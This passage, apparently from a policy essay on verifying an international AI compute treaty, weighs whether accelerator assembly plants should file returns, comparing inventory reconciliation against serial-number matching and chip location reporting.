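Assembly plants may also be a good place to install verification equipment. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-proof enclosures around whole servers that would prevent the servers from running forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart suggest fitting similar devices to accelerators before they reach the data centre. If states adopted either idea, somebody would have to install and check millions of devices. Doing this at the factory, before the case is closed, would be much easier than sending technicians to data centres. Inspectors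 overseeing the work could count the accelerators at the same time.

All this depends on governments declaring their plants honestly. It would work much better among states that mainly fear smuggling and theft by private firms than between the United States and China, which would each want assurance against the other's government. A government could set up an undeclared workshop for less than the price of the accelerators inside it.

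### Assembly as a cross-check

Another approach is to compare the packagers' total with data centre registers, then use assembly returns to explain the difference.

Suppose that in a treaty's first year packagers ship 5.4 million accelerators and data centres register 4.45 million new ones, a gap of 950,000. If an accelerator normally takes two months to get from the packager to a working rack, about 900,000 should still be on the way at the end of the year, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. That is enough for ten hidden sites of 5,000 accelerators each. But if the journey takes one week longer than the verifier assumed, another 104,000 would be on the way, and slow deliveries could explain the whole shortfall.

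Assembly returns would replace the assumption with a count. Board, tray and rack plants would report what they held on the last day of the year, and chip designers would report the packages in their warehouses. If these stocks and the goods in transit totaled 900,000, the 50,000 would really be missing, and the plants' separate balances would show roughly where they had gone.

Used this way, assembly declarations depend less on every workshop being declared. A secret workshop would still be absent from them, but its accelerators would show up as missing between the packager and the data centres. To hide them, a state would also have to falsify its packaging figures or those of a declared plant or data centre. Even for Huawei's accelerators, which need not leave China, a consistent set of false figures would be harder to maintain than a single false total.

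### Leaving assembly out

The best argument against assembly returns is that serial numbers could do the same job with fewer reports. Packagers would give the international body the serial numbers of the accelerators they ship, and data centres would register each accelerator on arrival. If an accelerator was still unregistered after, say, four months, the body would ask the chip's designer where it was. Nobody would need to estimate how long deliveries take, and hundreds of small server builders would not have to file anything.

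Inspectors acceptable to both Washington and Beijing will be scarce, and this approach would let them concentrate on data centres and a few packaging plants. Assembly is also the easiest production stage to repeat in secret, so inspecting it may be a poor use of their time. Baker and colleagues argue that a cheat will choose whichever part of a verification system is least likely to catch them, so strengthening other parts does little good.

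Chips that can report their own location would make the case stronger. Scher and Thiergart describe servers that would estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to them. In 2024 they thought a secure version was at least two years away, mainly because a state might extract a chip's secret key and use it to respond from somewhere else.

Matching serial numbers has its own weaknesses. A four-month deadline is long when 1,000 H100s can reach the draft treaty's ban in 12 days, but a shorter one would produce thousands of false alarms from accelerators still on a factory floor. Matching also relies on the packagers' lists. If a packager left 50,000 accelerators off its list and they went through an ordinary server plant, matching would not show them as missing, but the plant's own return would show more accelerators coming in than the packager had declared.

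If an accelerator went missing, the body would have to ask each company that had handled it for receiving and shipping records. Assemblers would therefore need to keep most of the same records whether or not they filed returns. Exempting assemblers from filing would save the work of preparing and checking returns every quarter, but the body would not see a plant's figures until something had gone wrong.
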